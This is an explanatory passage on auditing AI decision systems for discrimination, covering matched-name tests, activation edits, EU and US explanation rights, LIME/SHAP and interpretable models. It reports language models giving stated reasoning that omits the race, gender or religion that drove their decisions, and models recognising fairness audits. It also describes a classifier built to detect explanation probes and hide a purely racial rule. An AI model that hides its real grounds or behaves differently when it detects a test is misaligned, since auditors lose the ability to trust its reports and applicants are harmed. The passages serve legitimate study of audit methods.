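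A small gap can hide a lot of inconsistency. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), although its gap was only 3 points. Most of the differences cancelled out in the average, but some applicants still missed an interview. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries, where changing the name changed how models assessed the candidate but did not consistently favour any group. Auditors who compare only averages would miss this inconsistency, but they can find it by counting the pairs with different answers.

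Newer models do well in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the name. They made 40,726 requests, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. When the models ranked candidates, being first on the list had an effect about as large as the largest effect of race, or larger.

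This doesn't show that the effect of race is zero. In lending and medical triage rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran could not rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier research. *AgentFairBench* (2026) likewise leaves open whether its mostly negative results reflect fair models or a small sample.

Some smaller models do much worse when an applicant's neighbourhood suggests their race or ethnicity. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each model every application twice, once with details of the actual area and once with details of a mostly white area with similar incomes, and kept the applicant's finances the same. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic areas, but 34.0% of the same applications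 when they appeared to come from mostly white areas.

Another model, Mistral 7B, refused the two versions at nearly equal rates. But among New York applications from Hispanic areas that it refused in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the white-area copies. Auditors who checked only approvals would have missed this difference. Both results may exaggerate what would happen at a bank, because the prompts stated the share of minority residents but left out credit scores, so the models had little other information to use.

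Auditors also have to choose what to change. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. However, the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, that effect accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

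A name can suggest education or income as well as race, so *FairFund-Bench* (2026) used names that people had rated as similarly competent and hard-working. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that using different signals for the same group could change the size and even the direction of the measured bias. An audit that finds no bias is therefore good evidence about the signals and tasks it tested, but weaker evidence about others.

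### Bias that the model does not mention

A model's bias can also depend on the surrounding text in the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that telling models not to discriminate kept bias close to zero in simple hiring tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups despite the same warnings. The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

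The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks found no mention even when they looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had reversed its decision after they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender. Counting interviews by race and gender would have revealed more about the bias than reading the reasoning.

The researchers then reduced the bias by editing the activations of models whose weights are public. They found a direction for race, *u*, of length 1, in much the same way that Anthropic found one for the signal that a model is being tested. While the model read a résumé, they changed its activations, *v*, to

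*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* · *u* measures how far the activations point along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between its average values for the two races. The edit sets *v* · *u* to *b* for every candidate and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender. The remaining bias was below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

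This remedy was a practical success for interpretability, since instructions alone had failed. But the researchers found the bias and checked the remedy by comparing decisions, which did not require them to understand how the model chose candidates.

### Intent and proxies

Some discrimination works through a *proxy*, an input that stands in for a characteristic the model does not receive. A lender that wanted to avoid lending to an ethnic minority could leave ethnicity out of its model and include postcodes. An auditor would see that the lender refused minority applicants more often, but the lender could reply that more people default in the areas where those applicants live.

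Repayment records can test this reply. If postcodes do not help to predict repayment among borrowers of the same ethnicity, they are useful to the model only as a proxy for ethnicity. Whether the lender intended this is likely to be clearer from its staff's emails and the alternatives they rejected than from the network's weights.

Auditing is harder when nobody knows which inputs act as proxies. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that the text of a résumé can reveal a person's identity to language models even after the identifying details are removed. Auditors cannot test every phrase by hand.

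Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases using only the model's inputs and outputs. A language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might influence the decision. For each attribute, the system writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it, and checks whether the decisions differ significantly. It also checks how often the model under test gives the attribute as a reason.

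The researchers ran this search on seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It found the race and gender effects that earlier researchers had tested for by hand, and others they had not looked for, such as the effect of how formally an applicant wrote. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Religion appeared among its stated reasons in only 12.4% of the cases where it changed the decision. The search can still miss any attribute that the first model does not generate.

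Looking inside a model can add evidence about why it made a decision. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges over candidates linked to mostly white universities of broadly similar standing. The models might have been responding to race or to something else about the colleges. The researchers' edit, derived from a separate set of invented examples, also removed most of this preference, which suggests the models had inferred race from the college.

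An auditor would find it hard to establish this from decisions alone, since no two colleges differ only in the race of their students. The finding is some of the best evidence in this area that people need to understand the models to judge fairness, because it bears on *why* the models preferred certain candidates. It is not conclusive, because the direction the researchers edited may also carry other information correlated with race.

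### Small groups and missing outcomes

Agarwal and colleagues had only 44 pairs for mostly Black areas in California, and advise caution about the results. In a matched-case audit, an auditor who can run the model can often fix a small sample by inventing more applications. Small samples are harder to fix when measuring error rates, which depend on what real people did. Suppose 50 members of a small group did not reoffend and a tool flagged five of them. The tool's actual false positive rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Inspecting the tool might reveal that it penalises something common in the group, which would be a reason to investigate but would not establish the false positive rate.

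Sometimes the outcomes needed to judge fairness do not exist. Imagine that a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of those approved repay. It never learns how many of the 400 it refused would have repaid. It turned away 7% of its creditworthy applicants if that number is 40, and 27% if it is 200. The lender could be making the 7% error with one ethnic group and the 27% error with another, and its records would look the same for both groups.

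A full account of the network's mechanism would explain why it refused those 400 people, but it would not show whether they would have repaid. The lender could find out by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, at the cost of some bad loans. It might also be able to check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Obermeyer and colleagues did not face this problem because the hospital had health records for patients whether or not the software selected them.

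Records can also be wrong in ways that differ between groups. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in a recent year, so some people recorded in the COMPAS data as not reoffending probably did reoffend. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 36% and 24%. A tool trained on these records will treat a difference in policing as a difference in behaviour, and an audit that uses the same records will not expose the mistake. To find it, people would need to know about the difference in policing, which they cannot learn from the model's weights.

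### Systems that pass the audit

A company could train a model to pass an audit without making it fair. For example, the model might learn to give the same score to applications that differ only in the name, but still discriminate between real applicants, whose applications always differ in other ways too.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that models recognise the usual kind of audit. When they asked models to rank four identical applications under names that suggested different races, the models always ranked them equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties make the test uninformative, but they do not prove that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood.

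The researchers therefore disguised the test by using applications of different quality and rotating the names, so that across many rankings each race appeared equally often at every level of quality. Models then identified the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time when they answered in their own words. When given a list of possible purposes, they picked fairness for 70% of the disguised tests, but also for 74% of similar rankings that involved no comparison between races, so those answers are weak evidence of what the models had noticed.

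A regulator can run disguised tests without access to a model's internals, and it can keep the cases secret and change them each year. It can also audit decisions a company has already made about real people. A company can still manipulate a single measure. If the regulator looks only at approval rates, a lender could equalise them by approving some minority applicants at random, many of whom would then default. The regulator would catch this by also checking repayment rates.

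## Whether affected people are owed reasons

An audit can show that a lender's decisions are fair overall without showing whether a particular applicant's refusal was justified. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 people in a year, 40 of them because it had someone else's debts on their files. If such mix-ups are equally common in every ethnic group, an audit that compares outcomes across groups will not reveal them. Auditors who also checked the files could work out that 2% of refusals were mistaken, but each refused applicant would learn only that there was a 2% chance the lender had made a mistake about her.

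To judge whether the refusal was justified, she needs to know something about the grounds for it, because knowing whether she would have repaid would not settle that either. If the lender approves only people whose chance of repaying is at least 90%, most of those it refuses at 84% would have repaid. Refusing them can still be justified, provided the lender applied an acceptable rule to the correct facts.

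Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* separates substantive fairness, which includes accuracy and non-discrimination, from procedural fairness, which includes due process and a right to an explanation. If a lender owes an applicant reasons and gives none, it has been procedurally unfair to her even if its forecast was right. But she doesn't need to understand the model to know that she was given no reasons. A right to reasons therefore supports the objection that a lender with an opaque model may be unable to give people the reasons it owes them, but it doesn't show that people cannot judge opaque models.

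### Arguments for a right to reasons

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, which is justified when people need it to protect an important interest. The argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to adapt their behaviour to the rules.
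2. Opacity seriously threatens this interest in hierarchical institutions that people do not choose to be part of.
3. People need explanations of the rules to protect the interest.
4. The cost of providing these explanations is tolerable.

Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to rule-based causal and normative explanations. In the loan case, a causal explanation might be that the lender counts debts above 40% of income heavily against an applicant. A normative explanation might be that people with such debts default more often, and that the lender may reasonably avoid those losses.

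Neither explanation mentions neurons or weights. But someone has to know the network's rule to state it truthfully, and the network may not follow any rule short enough to state. A lender could still tell the applicant which changes to her file would have led to approval. That would help her plan, at least until the lender retrained the network and made the advice out of date.

The second premise is more convincing for a tax office than for one of many competing lenders, since a refused borrower can try another lender (unless they all use the same score). The fourth is hard to assess in general. Publishing the rules lets some applicants improve their figures without becoming safer borrowers, for example by moving debt into a relative's name. Explanations may also have greater drawbacks when nobody can list the right criteria in advance. A panel choosing researchers could commit to a checklist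 that candidates can verify, but it would then miss good researchers whose strengths aren't on the list. If the panel departs from the checklist, candidates will find it harder to check whether its stated reasons are the real ones.

Some political philosophers argue that people in power have a duty to explain their decisions because power must be legitimate. They argue that new power over people is permissible only if those who hold it follow legitimate procedures and have proper authority, because otherwise it endangers individual liberty, citizens' equal standing and their ability to govern themselves. Where the power amounts to governing, reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to determine that it is legitimate, which they can do only if those in power can explain how they make decisions. Those in power therefore owe this duty to the whole community, including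 people who have never had a decision go against them.

This argument comes closer to the necessity claim than Vredenburgh's does, because on this view people need an explanation to judge whether power is legitimate. However, much of that explanation could be about the institution. Suppose a welfare agency uses a network to choose which claims to investigate. Citizens may want to know who authorised this, what the developers trained the network to predict, how they tested it and who can overrule it. The agency can answer all of these without knowing what any weight means. If the law forbade the agency to select people by nationality, it would have more trouble telling citizens whether the network did so indirectly, though audits could provide part of the answer. The argument also applies more clearly to the agency than to a private lender, which probably does not govern anyone.

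In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant argue that decision-makers owe people "duties of consideration" while deciding about them. They argue that these duties concern both what decision-makers believe and how they act, and that automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate them. They treat such violations as a weighty reason against using opaque systems, but not as grounds for a total ban.

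These duties might require a lender to have good grounds for its beliefs about a loan applicant and to give proper weight to the facts that matter in her case. A lender that follows a forecast with no idea which facts produced it might fail to do this, even if the forecast is correct and she never asks for a reason. An explanation written afterwards would not make up for the failure.

The lender could reply that a well-tested forecast is a good ground for belief, as reliabilists hold. This is a reasonable defence of what the lender believes about the applicant, but a weaker defence of how it treated her. Suppose her file mentions a long illness that explains several missed payments. The network's good record does not show that anyone gave the illness proper weight. But a loan officer who reviewed the case could give it proper weight without understanding the network.

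### Accuracy, correction and appeal

Critics of a right to explanation think it is often the wrong way to protect people. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The versions they consider include a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained and a right based on public reason, the idea that a state should justify its decisions on grounds its citizens can share. They accept that explanations can serve important moral purposes, but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor doubts that automated systems can yield the explanations people want for moral reasons, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

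A lender could offer three protections without explaining its network. It could validate the network's accuracy, which London regards as a way of holding those who use it to account. It could also let applicants see and correct their files, and have a loan officer make a new decision on any appeal. Correction alone would be enough for the 40 people with someone else's debts on file, if they noticed the mistake.

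Refused applicants might not notice a mistake in a file with 600 entries. Checking each entry for a minute would take ten hours, so 2,000 applicants would spend 20,000 hours finding 40 mistakes. A short list of the entries that counted most against each applicant would save nearly all of this time, if the list included the mistaken entries.

Correction doesn't help when an entry is true but misleading. Suppose another applicant opened her bank account a year ago, after 12 years as a reliable customer of a different bank. The network treats her as someone with a short history. Nothing in her file is wrong, and she has no reason to mention the old account unless someone tells her that the age of the new one counted against her. An appeal would help only if she happened to mention the old account or the loan officer thought to ask. Even then, the officer might defer to the network because it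 is usually right.

These protections are therefore a good answer to someone who demands to know how the network works, but a poorer answer to an applicant who wants to know which facts counted against her. People have long expected loan officers to say which facts counted, even though nobody can inspect their brains. A lender that uses a network can usually find this out by changing entries in the applicant's file and running the network again.

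### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people rights over decisions that computers make about them without human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. These include the right to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

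A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the company told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that, according to an Austrian court, showed her credit standing was very good.

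An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose much more, including the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

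The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company had to make it concise and intelligible, and could not use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The judges said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. They suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

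The judges said the main purpose of the right was to help people contest decisions. People can challenge an automated decision, give their own point of view and have a human intervene, but the judges thought these rights would not fully protect someone who could not understand the reasons for the decision. Their reasoning is close to Vredenburgh's argument, but is more about objecting to past decisions than planning for future ones.

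The explanation the CJEU requires is different from an understanding of the mechanism. A lender might comply by correctly telling an applicant how a lower debt ratio would have changed the result, which it could work out with only black-box access to its own network. Handing over all 160,200 weights of the network described earlier would not comply. The word "actually" still excludes a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the model did. The expert in this case assumed there was a formula to disclose, so the ruling leaves some doubt about how a company should state the "principles" of a network when nobody knows them.

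A company cannot easily avoid these duties by leaving the final step to someone else. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the court decided that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. A company also cannot refuse to explain merely by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

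Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for assessing credit. According to the text in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a forecast.

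It is less clear when people can use this right. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the original starting date as 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force a week before that date. It postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties that come with them, until 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change the date for Article 86, which is in another chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until the rules that define them are in force. Refused borrowers will probably have to wait until December 2027, although a court could read the law differently.

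Some people may wait longer for an explanation. Under the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep using a network from 2026 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. The lender's duty to explain could depend on whether retraining the network on new records counts as a significant change of design.

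The GDPR may also change. In August, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend it.

### American credit notices

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to provide a statement of reasons. According to WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*, the regulation that implements the Act requires the lender to name its main reasons, and vague ones are not enough.

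The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing someone, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. JD Supra concluded that a lender may violate the Act by using a model so complex that the lender cannot explain a refusal.

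Under that interpretation, a model can be unlawful to use for lending because it is opaque, however accurate it is. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but this did not remove the duty in the Act and the regulation. That duty requires a lender to identify the main reasons for a refusal, but not to explain how the network combines its inputs. A post-hoc explanation of which inputs lowered the forecast most may be enough.

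### One refused loan

Imagine that a lender's network gives an applicant an 84% chance of repaying, and the lender automatically refuses anyone below 90%. Her file shows debts equal to 45% of her income, one year with her current bank and three late payments. The late payments belong to someone else with the same name. The lender runs the network again with one entry changed at a time:

| Change to her file | Forecast |
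|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| No late payments | 91% |
| Debts at 35% of income | 88% |
| Debts at 30% of income | 92% |
| Five years with her bank | 87% |

Under the GDPR, she could ask for her personal data and an explanation of how the lender used it. If the lender told her that it would have approved her without the late payments, she would know what to dispute. But it might instead tell her, also truthfully, that it would have approved her if her debts had been 30% of her income. She might then spend a year paying off debts when a phone call to dispute the late payments would have been enough. She could still find the late payments in her data, which the GDPR entitles her to see even if the explanation does not mention them.

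Once Article 86 applies to the system, she could learn the main elements of the decision and that the refusal followed automatically from a forecast below 90%. She would have good grounds for arguing that the late payments were a main element, since the lender would have approved her without them. Article 86 would matter more if a loan officer had made the final decision and the GDPR right did not apply.

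An American lender would have to send her its principal reasons. These would probably include both her debts and the late payments, but their order could depend on the lender's method. Removing the late payments raises the forecast by seven points. Lowering her debts to 35% of her income raises it by four points, and lowering them to 30% raises it by eight. If the lender gave only one reason, the choice between 35% and 30% could determine whether she found out about the mistake.

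None of these rules would entitle her to an explanation of the network's mechanism, and she would not need one to correct her file. She does need the lender to tell her truthfully what its network did, and she cannot check that herself. Under the CJEU ruling, a regulator or court can examine material that the lender wants to keep secret. If the regulator or court could also run the network, it could repeat the changes in the table and compare the results with what the lender told her.

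## Whether explanations help people judge AI decisions

A lender can give an applicant a list of the inputs that counted most against her, and ordinary software can produce such a list for almost any model. Premise 3 of the necessity claim sets a higher standard. If people need understanding to answer questions that a model's outputs leave open, explanations should make them better at telling sound models from faulty ones. Explanations may not help, either because they misdescribe the model or because people draw the wrong conclusions from accurate ones.

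### How a program explains one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used program that explains single predictions without looking inside the model. One of the paper's examples was a classifier that sorts messages from online discussion groups by whether they are about atheism or Christianity. To explain how it classified one message, LIME makes thousands of copies with some words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple formula to the results.

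Suppose the classifier gives a message a 90% chance of being about atheism. With invented figures for just two of its words, the copies might look like this:

| "Posting" | "God" | Chance of atheism |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 90% |
| Removed | Kept | 30% |
| Kept | Removed | 95% |
| Removed | Removed | 35% |

The formula 0.35 + 0.60 × (Posting) − 0.05 × (God) fits all four rows, where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. LIME would report that "Posting" was the main reason for the classification. With more words, no simple formula fits every copy, so LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

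L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the classifier, and L measures how badly *g* matches it on the altered copies. The weighting π gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Ω penalises complicated formulas, in practice by limiting the number of words they use.

A classifier trained to tell messages in a Christianity newsgroup from those in an atheism newsgroup was right about 94% of held-out messages, but it relied partly on irrelevant words. "Posting", for example, comes from the message headers and has nothing to do with religion, but it appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A version trained without many such words was right about 88.6% of held-out messages, but it did better on web pages about the two subjects, getting 69.0% right against 57.3% for the original. People with no training in machine learning who saw explanations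 from both versions were good at picking the one that would work better outside the newsgroups. Others improved the original by marking irrelevant words for deletion, which took each of them under four minutes a round.

This is good evidence that explanations can correct a misleading test score. The web pages exposed the same fault, but people could read the explanations before anyone had collected those pages.

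### Faults that people were not looking for

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, and then the same predictions with the most influential parts of each picture highlighted. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

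The conditions were favourable because the students had all studied machine learning, nearly half had thought of snow without help, and snow is easy to recognise once a program highlights it. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without the highlighting.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test by planting shortcuts in the training images of several networks, such as a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. The explanations often pointed to the tag in images that contained it, but gave no clear sign of a problem in images without it. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag has no reason to choose images that contain it. Some heat maps also highlighted the tag when the network was ignoring it, which would be a false alarm.

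The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some participants which shortcuts to look out for. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map of influential pixels | 3 | 3 |
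| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who knew about the shortcuts and saw the concept scores rejected the faulty classifiers. Someone has to name a concept before it can be scored, so the method that worked best requires someone to suspect a particular shortcut first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this finding and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score explanation methods, but leaves open whether people looking at the explanations would notice the shortcuts.

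### Explanations that do not match the model

Heat maps can look convincing even when they depend little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned. The maps from one popular method, guided backpropagation, did not change. They resembled the output of a program that only outlines the objects in a picture. Two other methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed the test because their maps changed.

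*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed a version in which each picture contained several objects and only one determined the right answer, so the original test may have been too strict for that method. The original test still showed that people cannot tell by eye whether a map describes the network. Developers continue to use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image model designed to be interpretable.

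Someone can also build a model to mislead the explanation. LIME and a related program, SHAP, learn about a model by feeding it altered inputs, and many of these look nothing like real cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to tell altered inputs from real ones and used it to switch between two classifiers:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks real, and ψ(*x*) otherwise

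The classifier decided purely by race on real defendants but used a harmless feature on altered inputs, so the explanation programs attributed its decisions to that feature and did not flag race. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test works the same way. But comparing the decisions for Black and white defendants would have exposed this classifier immediately, because it put all the Black defendants in one category and everyone else in the other. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to defend explanation programs against this kind of deception.

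The explanation programs make mistakes even without sabotage. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran LIME on a readable model, so they knew which inputs mattered most. LIME identified only about six of the top ten, however many samples it took. SHAP did better but needed hundreds of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues had found that LIME recovered over 90% of the important words in simple text models, but those models used at most ten words for any one prediction.

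### The case against requiring explanations in health care

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued against legally requiring explanations. A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second model that imitates the opaque one, so the reasons it gives may not be the reasons for the prediction. They call the result "ersatz understanding" because users believe they understand the model better when they don't. Changing a few pixels can also produce a quite different explanation of the same diagnosis. If regulators approved only models that a simple formula can imitate, developers might have to give up the most accurate ones for reading scans or genetic sequences.

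They want regulators to rely more on clinical trials of how a device performs when its intended users operate it. They also want users to be able to change the inputs and see how the output changes, as the lender did by removing three late payments from an applicant's file and running the network again. This shows how the model itself behaves, whereas LIME's formula only approximates the model.

The argument is sound, but it only covers what regulators should require. Babic and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations may help researchers generate hypotheses to test, which is roughly how researchers used heat maps to find the markers on X-rays. They also make an exception for allocating scarce care. To decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use a model that people can understand, even if it is less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure.

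### Using models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin says post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

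The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. One of Rudin's examples to the contrary is the COMPAS risk tool. A learning program found three rules that forecast arrests in the Florida data about as well as COMPAS did. They predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

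COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in a defendant's file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A model with three rules matches COMPAS's accuracy, and a judge can check those rules in seconds. However, COMPAS's forecasts were right only about six times in ten, so matching it is not a demanding test of accuracy.

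Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. But because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct errors in the data, which improved the forecasts much more than changing algorithms did. Comparisons on a fixed dataset don't measure this benefit.

Recent research supports Rudin for some tabular data. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten kinds of model on a survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. One was a modern version of the model that Caruana used for pneumonia, with a separate curve for each input. Its AUC was 0.843, against 0.844 for the best opaque model. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the same kind of readable model had the highest average AUC across 40 datasets, 0.919, while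 two opaque models averaged 0.917.

Other comparisons are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks models by how often they beat one another, using the Elo system from chess. The readable model scored 1,292 and the leader 1,569, a gap that implies the leader would beat it on about 83% of datasets. Opaque models have since improved. *TabAbax* (2026) reports classification results for 98 datasets, in which the top model won 81% of its comparisons with other models and the best linear model won 29%. The leaders are large networks that developers train on many tables and then apply to new ones.

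These findings are compatible, because a ranking is based on how often a model wins, not by how much. A model could lose every comparison by 0.001 and come last, but a hospital would hardly notice the difference. Sometimes the margin is large, though. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets with a score that runs from 0 to 1. The best readable model came close to the best opaque one on most datasets, but on one it scored 0.878 against 0.942. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and the best opaque model scored 0.974.

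Developers therefore have to try readable models, possibly several kinds, on their own problem to learn what they would lose by using one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at sorting cases into categories. Some of the methods that produce the simplest models also took much longer to train. Rudin acknowledges the extra work but thinks it is worthwhile when the stakes are high, and proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The other would require companies that introduced an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods were.

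Both rules depend on comparing models' measured performance, a kind of evidence that would be insufficient if the necessity claim were true. Rudin's case is a strong reason to prefer a readable model when it performs as well as an opaque one, but a weaker reason to think that people cannot judge the opaque one.

Readability seems to have added little in the heart attack study. Researchers had earlier reported AUCs of about 0.89 on the same survey, but their models used two inputs, an angina diagnosis and a chest scan, that often result from heart disease already being known. Removing these inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. People could have spotted the problem from a list of inputs. The readable model also detected 75% of women's heart attacks and 89% of men's, and an opaque model had almost the same gap. Editing the readable model's curves for sex and adjusting the scores reduced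 the gap to about one percentage point, but setting different thresholds for men and women worked about as well, on both models.

Rudin's claim is harder to assess for images. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) write that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even in place of a deep network. Rudin had earlier written only that developers can build "some forms of interpretability" into image models without losing accuracy. One form is reasoning from cases, in which a model might classify an X-ray by comparing it with similar earlier ones and show them to a radiologist, who could then see whether the comparison is sensible. But if a deep network measures the similarity, the radiologist still doesn't know whether it matched the lungs or, say, the hospital's metal marker.

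Nobody has built a readable language model that can do what the large opaque ones do. Researchers are experimenting with networks in which most of the weights are zero, so that people can trace the remaining connections. For now, people who want to understand a chatbot have to study an opaque model or read what it writes about its own reasoning.

### Partial accounts of language models

Mechanistic researchers have worked out how small networks do certain kinds of arithmetic. Since 2024 they have also been able to break down the activity of models with billions of weights into patterns, called features, that people can often label. But Barez and colleagues describe a widening gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They also note that features can change when researchers retrain the program that finds them from a different random starting point. If two runs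 on the same model give different lists of features, neither list is complete.

Barez and colleagues list "false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding" among the risks of this research. Suppose researchers find a sensible mechanism behind 90% of the loan refusals made by a lender's model. A regulator who sees a clear diagram of how debts and missed payments led to those refusals may relax, although any discrimination could be in the other 10%. An error rate of 10% would have made it clearer to the regulator how much was left to check.

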